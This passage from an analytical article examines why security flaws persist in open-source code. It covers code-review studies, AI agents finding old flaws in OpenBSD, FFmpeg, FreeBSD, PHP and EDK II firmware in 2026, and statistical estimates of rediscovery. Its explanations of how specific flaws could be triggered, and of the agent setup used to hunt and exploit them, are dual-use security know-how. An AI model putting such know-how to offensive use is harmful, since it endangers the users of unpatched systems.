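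But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in reviewing earlier security fixes. This seems the more useful finding, and it fits both experiments by Braz and colleagues. In those, years of professional experience made no measurable difference, but people who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code tended to do better.

### The defence of open review

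Linux Foundation head Jim Zemlin defended Linus's Law in 2015, after a year of serious flaws in open-source software. In those cases, he said, "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Internet News, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*, 2015). That is probably fair for Heartbleed, but people can say the same of any flaw that lasted.

A better defence is that open review can work even if most readers are poor at it, as long as a few are experts. Before the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues gave the code to two security engineers, who each found both flaws. Two people are a tiny sample, and they knew the exercise was about security, but they did far better than the typical participant.

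Publishing the code also lets experts unknown to the project examine it. Alexopoulos and colleagues traced who had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in Linux, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's software, including Firefox. About 80% of the reports came from 20% of the reporters. But first-time reporters contributed a significant share every year, and only 35% of all reporters had ever contributed code to the project.

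Outsiders also find flaws in secret code by testing the running program. But Matthew Finifter of Berkeley compared testing web applications without seeing their code to reading the code, and concluded that reading was more effective. He also found the two methods complementary, and outsiders can use both on open-source software.

Code review catches some vulnerabilities before release. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined about 267,000 review requests in ten open-source projects, identified 413 vulnerable changes and concluded that reviewers can catch common types of vulnerability. The 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues cites a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Neither result gives a detection rate for real projects, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed.

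### From 150 lines to a mature project

The experiments may underestimate how many flaws the reviewers of a mature project catch. The participants saw unfamiliar code, usually once, and had nothing at stake. Maintainers know their code well, and other people may read it over many years.

On the other hand, the flaws in the experiments by Braz and colleagues were easier to find than many real ones, because the reviewer could see everything relevant in about 150 lines. To catch Log4Shell, a reviewer had to know how JNDI could end up running an attacker's code. Real flaws also tend to arrive in large changes. Another abstract in the RIT list reports that in the Apache web server, commits that contributed to vulnerabilities changed more than twice as much code on average as other commits.

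The participants may also have been more motivated than most reviewers. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 left before finishing. If the least interested people left, the detection rates are higher than an average reviewer's would be.

Every participant reviewed code that contained a flaw, but only about 3% of the Linux files Meneely studied had known vulnerabilities. A reviewer looking for security problems in Linux could read dozens of files without finding any. The experiments lasted a single session, so it is unclear whether a prompt would still help a reviewer who had found nothing for months.

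Still, the detection rates help explain how long flaws last. In the eleven projects with estimated lifetimes, half of the flaws were gone after about three years. The prompted reviewers in 2022 found about half of the planted flaws in one session. If real flaws were as easy to spot, and people found them only by reading the code, one such review every three years would be enough to produce the observed lifetimes. Real flaws are probably harder to spot, partly because many have already got past a reviewer, so people may be reading the code more often than that. But the calculation makes it plausible that a lot of code goes for years without anyone checking it for security flaws.

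## OpenBSD and FFmpeg, flaws aged 27 and 16 years found by AI in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg. Neglect is a poor explanation for why the flaws lasted so long. OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security, and FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world.

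### A number both before and after

Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which the sender numbers every byte, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender resends the rest. Originally, a receiver that had bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 could acknowledge only the first ten. SACK, an extension proposed in 1996, lets it acknowledge the later bytes too. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998.

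When an OpenBSD machine sends data, it keeps a list of "holes", the ranges that the other side hasn't acknowledged. In this example the only hole is bytes 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD shrinks or deletes the holes it covers, and adds one to the end of the list if there is a new gap. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe two mistakes in this code:

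- OpenBSD checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible, but didn't check the start. This is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.
- If one acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also called for a new one, OpenBSD tried to attach the new hole to the last one on the list. There was no last one any more, so the machine crashed.

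The second mistake also looks harmless, because deleting the hole and creating a new one shouldn't happen together. The acknowledged range deletes the hole only if it starts at or before the beginning of the hole. It creates a new one only if it starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is beyond the hole, and no ordinary number meets both conditions.

But TCP sequence numbers have 32 bits and wrap around, so 4,294,967,295 is followed by 0. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way around the circle. Suppose the circle is a clock face, with the hole starting at 3 and the highest acknowledged byte at 4. A number at 9:30 is five and a half hours before 3 and five and a half hours after 4, so it counts as both before the start of the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte.

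Numbers in a real connection are never about two billion apart, but OpenBSD didn't check the start, so an attacker could choose a start that far away and meet both conditions. This let the attacker repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP.

OpenBSD (2026) released a patch on 25 March that added the missing check on the start and another check that a last hole exists. Beside the second check, a comment in the old code marked the pointer to the last hole as "not NULL", meaning that there was one. A reviewer who doubted this could have worked through the conditions and concluded that the comment was true, which it was for ordinary numbers. To see the problem, the reviewer had to connect the missing check, the deleted hole and the wrap-around.

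A fuzzer would also have had trouble finding the flaw. On the clock, only starts between 9 and 10 work, a span as wide as the gap between 3 and 4. If the gap in a real connection is 1,000 bytes, a randomly chosen start has at most about a one in four million chance of working. The fuzzer would also need an open connection with exactly one hole in it.

### The frame with 65,536 slices

Triggering FFmpeg's flaw also required a number that ordinary use never produces. The flaw is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. To smooth the edges of a block, FFmpeg sometimes uses the block next to it, but only if both are in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of each block's slice.

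FFmpeg stores slice numbers in a table of 16-bit entries, which can hold values up to 65,535. It first fills the table with 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so their slice numbers stay far below that value. But the slice counter has no upper limit, and an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices. Because counting starts at 0, the last slice is number 65,535. When FFmpeg handles a block from that slice at the edge of the picture, the filler value beyond the edge matches the slice number, so FFmpeg treats a block that doesn't exist as a real neighbour and writes outside its allocated memory.

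The filler value dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added the decoder. According to Carlini and colleagues, it only became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone restructured the code. Attackers could therefore have exploited it for 16 years, though the flaw is about 23 years old if counted from the first contributing commit. To find the problem, a reviewer in 2010 would have had to ask what the old filler value meant and whether a real slice could ever have the same number.

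Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, according to Anthropic's account in PiunikaWeb (2026), but runs with slice numbers like 3 and 12 test almost the same thing. Video fuzzers typically start with real files and alter them. A well-formed frame with 65,536 slices needs at least one block in each, or 16.8 million pixels in total, about twice as many as a 4K picture. Random changes to an ordinary clip are very unlikely to produce such a frame.

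More fuzzing of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped much. Two Google engineers fuzzed FFmpeg for over two years, first on about 500 processor cores and later on 2,000, without finding the slice vulnerability, which was in the code the whole time. By January 2014, the project had accepted 1,120 fixes for other bugs they had found, some of them security flaws (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014).

### One agent for each file

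Anthropic's search used rather simple machinery. It relied on agents, which are copies of the model that can run commands and act on the results. Carlini and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. They put the program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet access.
2. The model rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5.
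3. They started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated ones, with a prompt that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported nothing or wrote a report with an input that triggered the flaw.
4. A final agent received the report and checked whether the flaw was real and important enough to pursue.

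Giving each agent its own file kept hundreds of them from finding the same flaw. It also kept them from skipping important files that looked safe. Carlini and colleagues consider this very important, because people skip code on the assumption that "obviously someone would have checked that before."

The agents could also combine fuzzing and static analysis, which earlier tools did separately. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability*, called this kind of search a superset of both, though he admitted this was reductive. For the OpenBSD flaw, an agent could work out from the code which number would pass both the "before" and "after" checks, then send it.

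A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the SACK flaw. The run that found the SACK flaw cost less than $50, but nobody knew in advance which run would succeed, so anyone repeating the search would have to pay for the failures too.

Attributing the whole $20,000 to this one flaw would overstate its cost, because the money also produced other, less serious findings. If there were about 40 findings in all, the average cost was $500. Human experts then had to check the findings, which cost extra. On FFmpeg, Anthropic spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs, which found the slice flaw and several others.

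### A crash, a few stray bytes and a complete takeover

Neither the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw nor the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw was very dangerous. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical. It let an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, and they thought it would be hard to turn this into a working attack. The OpenBSD flaw let attackers crash a machine but not break into it. In the heise article *OpenBSD 7.9*, Plura points out that the developers classed the patch as a reliability fix, and doubts that the crash had ever happened in practice.

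The search also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's code for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. FreeBSD copied part of an incoming request into a 128-byte space, 32 bytes of which were already used. That left 96 bytes, but the only length check allowed up to 400, so an attacker could write 304 bytes too many and take full control of the server without a password. After several hours of scanning, Mythos Preview had found the flaw and written a working attack, with no human help after the first prompt.

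A human reviewer could have seen the overrun and still dismissed it. Compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs, often add a guard value that detects overruns before they do harm. FreeBSD's setting added one only to functions that stored text in such a space, and the programmer had declared this space as a list of numbers. Carlini and colleagues admit that from the code alone they might have thought the flaw unexploitable. A working attack showed that it was exploitable, as one had for the sudo bug in 2001.

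The mistake is about as simple as Heartbleed. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, the company that found many of the OpenSSL flaws, used it to question how much Mythos Preview had added. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports giving the faulty function to eight small or cheap models, all of which spotted the overrun. One also worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw. Fort, whose company sells systems built around models, concludes that the system matters more than the model.

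Fort had already isolated the right function, though, and finding it in an entire operating system was the hard part. He also tested six models on the corrected function. Only one consistently identified it as safe, and three reported a vulnerability every time. A model that flags every function will also flag all the vulnerable ones. Fort added this test after a reader pointed out the problem.

AISLE then built a scanner that runs small models over a whole codebase without telling them where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is much stronger evidence, although AISLE already knew about the flaw when it tested the scanner. The blogger tosanjay also knew about the FFmpeg flaw before finding it again, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the compiled program instead of the source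 code. This cost under $12, but the prompt pointed to the H.264 code, and the first attempt failed, so the blogger had to improve the tool's rules.

The choice of model matters when the system stays the same. Anthropic ran several models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source code. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

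Some critics say the FreeBSD flaw resembled an older one that was already public. Carlini and colleagues rightly argue that a model can't have memorised a flaw nobody knew about, but it could have memorised the pattern from the older flaw. If the critics are right, the model recognised a known mistake in a new place. This would be less impressive as reasoning, but the flaw was still exploitable, and human reviewers could have learned from the same example.

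The objection that Anthropic chose easy targets is stronger. Its researchers concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. AddressSanitizer, the tool that helped Böck find Heartbleed, stops a program when it accesses the wrong memory, so the errors it catches are hard to dispute. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with Opus 4.6, and all of them proved real. A flaw like Log4Shell gives no such clear signal, because the program is doing what its developers built it to do.

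Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview also found many such logic flaws, including ways to log in without a password, but they couldn't give details in April because the flaws were still unfixed. Some are now public. The dashboard Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November includes a way to become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in, and a way to forge certificates in the encryption library wolfSSL. But most of the CVE entries it lists are memory errors. The list doesn't show whether logic flaws are rarer or just harder for the agents to find and confirm.

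### From candidates to patches

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had found thousands more serious vulnerabilities. Outside contractors had checked 198 reports by hand, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. Fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had been fully patched, so readers had to take most of the findings on trust.

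The model has since proved less reliable at rating severity than at finding real flaws. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its programme to secure important software, covered 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. About five months into the programme, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the model's ratings with the maintainers' ratings. The model had rated 91.5% of the findings it examined as high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%.

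The ratings for a flaw can differ widely. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, a malformed subtitle file could make FFmpeg read a single byte before the start of its memory. The model rated this flaw critical, and the outside firm rated it medium. The 89% figure came from a small early batch and looks too optimistic as a guide to the rest.

By 2 November the counts, which include findings by other Claude models, were as follows:

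| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers will never fix it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the firms checking them, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them. The number of reports had fallen since October because Anthropic found that many duplicated its other findings.

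Garrity recounts that only one of the five findings reported in curl was a vulnerability, while one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. He also questions the high confirmation rate because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. However, Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits it and creates a new version, which weakens his argument.

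Writing in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the near-absence of patches "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic publishes digital fingerprints so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered a report, but these can't show that the report was right. It publishes them only for findings it has reported or plans to report, which are a minority of the candidates. By November, about one in eight reported flaws had a known patch. The patches and public CVE entries since June are better evidence than the fingerprints, and they make it hard to argue that the findings were largely imaginary.

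The delay also has ordinary causes. Anthropic said in May that many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. Several maintainers said they had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The more than 4,000 reported flaws without a known patch are no longer strictly dormant, since someone has recognised them, but they are still in the code.

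### More flaws in the same code

Before Mythos Preview, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find a flaw from 2003 in the part of Linux that shares files over NFS. Lynch (2026), in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, explains that Carlini used a short script to point the model at one source file after another, telling it each time that this was a hacking competition and that the flaw was probably in the file.

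An attacker exploits the flaw with two computers. The first locks a file and gives an owner's name 1,024 bytes long, which is unusual but allowed. The second requests the same lock. Linux denies the request with a 1,056-byte reply that includes the owner's name, but the memory set aside for the reply holds only 112 bytes. The rest of the reply overwrites the system's own memory with bytes the attacker has chosen.

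The programmer who chose 112 bytes wrote in the 2003 commit message that this was enough for the largest reply the code then had to store, and that locking would be added "soon". If that is accurate, the space was large enough when the code was committed, and the flaw became exploitable only when locking was added.

Carlini had several hundred more Linux crashes that he hadn't had time to check, and he didn't want to send the maintainers unverified reports. Older models found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 found. Linux maintainer Willy Tarreau, quoted by InfoQ, said the security team used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct.

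Others have found more flaws in code that Anthropic had already searched. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, reports that his company found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished. Before Mythos Preview searched FFmpeg, Google had disclosed 13 vulnerabilities that its AI system Big Sleep found there. The security company depthfirst then used its own agents to find 21 more. depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* puts the cost at about $1,000 and says that several of the flaws were 15 to 20 years old.

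depthfirst presents this as a tenth of what Anthropic spent. The comparison is loose, because the two companies found different flaws and Anthropic didn't say how many it had found for its $10,000. But the finds do show that at least 21 vulnerabilities remained after years of fuzzing and two searches by AI.

The total number of flaws is much harder to estimate. If two independent searches of the same version each found 20 flaws, a reasonable estimate of the total would be 40 if they had 10 flaws in common, and 400 if they had only one. The searches of FFmpeg can't be compared this way because developers fixed flaws between them, so later searches couldn't find those flaws again.

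Even so, if FFmpeg had been nearly free of flaws, depthfirst should have found almost nothing. Many flaws probably remain, including some that none of these systems can find yet. They are still sparse. FFmpeg has about 1.5 million lines of code, and depthfirst found one vulnerability for roughly every 71,000 lines, so a careful reader could get through more than a thousand pages without coming to one.

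## PHP and server firmware, old flaws found more than once in 2026

Successive AI searches of FFmpeg found different flaws. The programming language PHP and the firmware that starts most servers each had an old flaw that separate searches found in 2026. If honest researchers can find the same flaw within days or months of each other, an attacker may find it too, perhaps before there is a fix.

### A memory limit that could corrupt memory

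Sabin reports that nearly 70% of websites use PHP, which runs WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia. A PHP process handles one visitor's request after another and is supposed to clear its memory between them. PHP also limits how much memory each request may use, so that a single request can't exhaust the server. The two PHP2Shell flaws came from how PHP handled requests that failed partway through.

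The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a statement from the non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, describes both flaws. In the first, PHP stopped work and went straight to cleanup when a request reached its memory limit. If it had been building a record in memory, it could later treat the incomplete record as finished and corrupt its own memory. In the second, PHP could keep a reference to a failed request's memory after a fatal error and use it while serving the next visitor. In the worst case, an attacker without a password could take control of the server.

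The age of the flaws is uncertain. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) write in *PHP2Shell*, a report from the security company Wiz, that the underlying flaws had been present for decades. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) traces the memory-limit behaviour to PHP 5.3, released in 2009. That makes the first flaw at least 17 years old, about twice the average that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated for PHP. But Daubois has not seen anyone exploit such old versions, so the flaw may have become exploitable only later.

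People had come close to finding the flaw several times. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, one of the security companies that reported PHP2Shell, begins in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier vulnerability involving PHP's memory limit. In 2020, a user reported that very long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind. This looked like a minor cleanup problem, and little came of the report.

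In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP, the project's first external audit in years. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab had reported, a core developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw. The developers considered how someone might exploit it but found no concrete way, and they had other, clearly harmful problems to deal with.

### Known, but not known to be dangerous

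PHP's security team tried to repair the flaw. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, describes three of the options. One would have broken existing programs, another made servers easier to knock offline, and the third required changes to thousands of add-ons that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

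From 2024, PHP's developers knew about the bug and suspected that it might be exploitable. In August 2026 they learned that it was. Sudo's developers had similar doubts about the sudo bug of 2001, but they released a fix before anyone showed that an attacker could use it. PHP's developers had not released a fix, so their users remained exposed.

It was reasonable to prioritize bugs with proven harm. Tzadik and colleagues describe an attack on PHP as near the limit of what human researchers could manage, because it needed a long chain of steps adjusted to each target. With AI models, they built and adapted working attacks on several applications within hours. A bug that seemed safe to leave in 2024, because exploiting it took rare skill and patience, was no longer safe to leave two years later, even though the faulty code had not changed.

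Most large projects have a list of old bugs that somebody once judged harmless. Some of these bugs can become dangerous because AI makes it easier to work out an attack. Many of the lists are public, so attackers can start from them. Projects could use AI to re-examine their old lists, though somebody would have to check the results.

The PHP case is also a problem for the second half of Linus's Law, Raymond's expectation that with enough people, someone would understand each problem quickly and the fix would be "obvious to someone". By 2024 PHP's developers understood the memory problem fairly well, but none of them saw an obvious fix. The eventual fix, which lets the running code finish its work before PHP stops the request, changed 390 files.

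### From the first report to the emergency release

The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026. Calif believed every AI lab had already audited PHP extensively and didn't expect to find anything critical. According to Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026), Calif was working in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. Within days, Calif found the memory-limit flaw by asking questions based on Esser's old work. Sabin credits an OpenAI model with part of the discovery, but Calif says the researchers' knowledge of PHP's history also mattered.

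The main dates come from the Foundation and Daubois, except for the attack attempt:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI reports the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 25 September | Developers propose the final fix |
| 17 October | Somebody attempts an attack |
| 20 October | The two CVE numbers leak |
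| 21 October | PHP releases the fix, a day earlier than planned |

The number of independent discoveries is less clear than the headlines suggested. The Foundation uses the word "independently" only for OpenAI. Wiz says it discovered the flaw, but Krazit writes that OpenAI and Wiz "later verified" Calif's finding. OpenAI's discovery was also not entirely separate from Calif's, because Calif was working in OpenAI's programme and had access to its models.

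The bugs stayed secret for ten weeks, until their CVE numbers began circulating on 20 October. Distributors were still packaging the fix, so the Foundation could bring the release forward by only a day. About five hours after the leak, Calif accidentally published a video of the attack. It deleted the video, but copies spread. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Some of Wikipedia's services also went down.

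Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix and three days before the leak, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attacker might have found the flaw independently, but many people knew about it by then. Tzadik and colleagues thank nine companies by name, and "many others", for helping to prepare defences, and any of them could have accidentally revealed something.

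Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaw before attackers did. The known dates fit this claim, since the attempt came two months after Calif's report, but a careful attacker could have used the flaw earlier and escaped notice.

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers began trying to exploit the flaw on a large scale soon after the release. Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) write in *PHP2Shell* that by 27 October they had seen only a limited number of attempts, none successful. Their data covered only the systems Wiz monitors and the first six days after the fix.

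### More PHP flaws in November

The October fix did not eliminate every variant of the problem, although Tzadik and colleagues wrote that it had. *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* (Bar, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed 17 more vulnerabilities on 19 November. Seven were critical, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the release also repaired an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Bash's developers also had to repair an incomplete fix after Shellshock.

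Sebastian Bergmann, who created the testing tool PHPUnit, found one of the seven. In *The wrong crash*, Bergmann (2026) explains that he had turned the pattern shared by the PHP2Shell flaws into an automatic check for anything that PHP kept after finishing a request but that still referred to the request's memory. In early November he was running a test to confirm a different bug when PHP crashed in an unexpected place. The check identified the variable responsible, which belonged to PHP's time zone handling.

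Coverity's engineers had done something similar after Heartbleed, when they changed their analyser to treat byte-swapped numbers as untrusted. Once someone has found a flaw, both attackers and defenders can look for others like it much more easily. Several finds soon after a famous one are therefore poor evidence of how likely anyone was to find those flaws before.

### A wrong length in server firmware

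Firmware is the software that runs when a computer is switched on, before the operating system. Most hardware makers build theirs from EDK II, an open-source project maintained by the TianoCore community. Part of EDK II lets a machine load its operating system over a network. Quarkslab says this is popular in data centres, where administrators may need to put the same system on thousands of machines.

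In April 2008 a programmer introduced a faulty length calculation into this code, so an oversized error message could overflow a fixed block of memory. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an attacker needs no password but must reach the machine during the short time it is starting up over the network. The attacker can always crash the machine, but taking control of it also requires knowing which firmware build it runs.

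Google's firmware team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system based on Google's Gemini models. Before an engineer sees the candidate flaws, the system checks them, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach them. The team then used the flaw to start an unapproved operating system on a machine where Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent this, was turned on. In early September an unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw by reading the code, without any crash reports. It also wrote a fix and tests, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending the fix to the maintainers.

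The Hacker News originally called the flaw 16 years old because in November 2010 programmers carried it into newer code for IPv6, the current version of the internet's addressing system. Google and Anthropic traced the calculation itself to 2008.

The flaw lasted so long partly because of neglect: the EDK II package that contains it has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. In January 2024 Quarkslab, the firm that audited PHP later that year, disclosed nine other vulnerabilities in the same package, known together as PixieFail. It found them during what it called "a cursory inspection". Several existed because the firmware used a length supplied by another machine without checking it, much as OpenSSL had done in Heartbleed.

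A quick look had found nine flaws, which strongly suggested that a longer look would find more. TianoCore recognised the problem, and in February 2026 it ranked the package first among those that needed a maintainer. Yet the code had received some attention. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, relays Anthropic's account that maintainers had revised the faulty code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it. How closely any of them examined the calculation is unknown.

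The fix entered EDK II's source code on 15 October, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). This ended the flaw's code lifetime at about eighteen and a half years, but machines remain unprotected until their manufacturers build the fix into firmware for each model and their owners install it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's first corrected versions date from 11 to 13 November. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Log4Shell's removal has been slow for a similar reason, since most users also get Log4j as part of another product.

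### What rediscovery measures

The rediscovery rate is the share of flaws known to one party that someone else finds independently within a given time, usually a year. It matters most for flaws that the first finder keeps secret, as spy agencies do with some flaws so that they can use them. Secrecy does the public little harm if nobody else is likely to find these flaws. But if rediscovery is common, criminals or other governments probably have some of them too, and the public would be safer if the agencies reported them.

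Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different parties find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied data on about 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret, along with working attacks. They estimated that such a flaw stays unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after its first discovery, and that outsiders find about 5.7% of a secret collection in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android. They estimated that two or more parties independently find 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year, a much higher rate than the RAND estimate.

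The gap is unsurprising because the studies covered different flaws. Herr and his co-authors used reports sent to large projects, some of which pay rewards, so many people were searching the same code. RAND studied flaws that a skilled group had chosen to develop into attacks, and the group may have preferred flaws that others were unlikely to notice.

Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. RAND could count a rediscovery only if the second finder made the flaw public, so it would miss a flaw that two spy agencies both kept secret. In the other study, people had little reason to report a flaw that a project had already fixed.

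RAND's researchers started with flaws that the group already knew about and followed them forward, including those still secret at the end. This gives their data an advantage over the flaw lifetimes from Alexopoulos and colleagues, which include only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed. RAND's average of 6.9 years corresponds to a discovery rate of about 0.14 a year, well below the 0.24 estimated from those lifetimes. (A steady 5.7% a year would give an average of more than 17 years, so RAND's two figures don't fit a single constant rate.) The lower rate supports the suspicion that 0.24 is too high, though secretly held flaws may be harder to find than most.

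All these figures date from before AI systems searched for flaws on a large scale. Google and Anthropic found the EDK II flaw about four months apart. The chance that someone else finds a given flaw within four months is about 2% at RAND's rate and 5% to 7% at Herr's.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate a total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many in a second catch have marks.

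Suppose one team finds 50 flaws in a program. A second team searches the same version without knowing the first team's results and finds 40, 10 of which the first team also found.

1. The second team found 10 of the first team's 50 flaws, which is 20%.
2. If it was equally good at finding all the other flaws, it found 20% of the total.
3. Its 40 flaws are therefore 20% of the total, which makes the total about 200.

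Between them, the teams found 80 different flaws (50 + 40 − 10), so about 120 remain.

The second step is the weak one because it assumes that the second team was as likely to find a flaw the first team had missed as one it had found. That is unlikely if the teams use similar AI models, since models trained on similar code will tend to recognise the same kinds of mistake and pick the same files as suspicious. Suppose the program contains 200 flaws, but because of this similarity the teams share 25 finds instead of 10. The same calculation gives 50 × 40 ÷ 25, or 80 flaws in total. The teams have found 65 different flaws, so they would conclude that 15 are left, when the true number is 135.

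In the extreme case, where both teams find the same 50 flaws, the estimate is that the program had 50 flaws and now has none, but the result might only mean that the two searches were alike. The method misses flaws that neither model can recognise. A project could get a better estimate by comparing an AI search with something quite different, such as a human audit or a fuzzer, but the estimate would probably still be low because some flaws are easy for everyone to find.

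If the teams divide the files between them, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the estimate will instead be far too high.

The estimate of how many flaws remain also depends on what counts as the same flaw. Wiz reported four exploitable bugs in PHP, which the developers grouped under two CVE numbers because the bugs shared root causes. If Calif and Wiz report different ways to exploit one underlying mistake, that could count as one flaw found twice or as two flaws found once each. Counting it as one flaw gives more overlap and a lower estimate.

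### What two double finds can show

PHP2Shell and the EDK II flaw don't show how often AI searches find the same flaws, because the number of flaws that only one party found is unknown. By early November, Anthropic had reported about 5,000 findings to maintainers. Even at RAND's rediscovery rate from before AI search, others would find nearly 300 of these within a year, so two such cases would not be unusual. Journalists are also more likely to write about a flaw when two famous companies have found it.

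The timing is more suggestive, since two parties reported a 17-year-old flaw on the same day. But Heartbleed's two finders were only twelve days apart in 2014, after flaws in similar software had drawn attention to such code. In 2026, researchers may have examined the same code because of a stronger model, or because a programme like Patch the Planet directed them to PHP.

The EDK II case is better evidence of a higher rate than PHP2Shell is, because Google and Anthropic used their own models and different methods. However, the package was already known to be a promising place to look because of PixieFail.

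Other cases suggest limited overlap between the flaws that different AI systems find. depthfirst found 21 more vulnerabilities in FFmpeg after Google and Anthropic had searched it. The earlier AI audits of PHP apparently either missed PHP2Shell or underestimated its severity.

The rediscovery rate has probably risen, if only because more capable searchers are now examining the same popular software, but these cases can't show by how much. Maintainers have better data because they see every report. The PHP Foundation says that since 1 July its security team has published 15 CVEs and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Counting the duplicates separately, with the date and finder of each, would be a first step towards measuring the rate.

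### The attackers' chances

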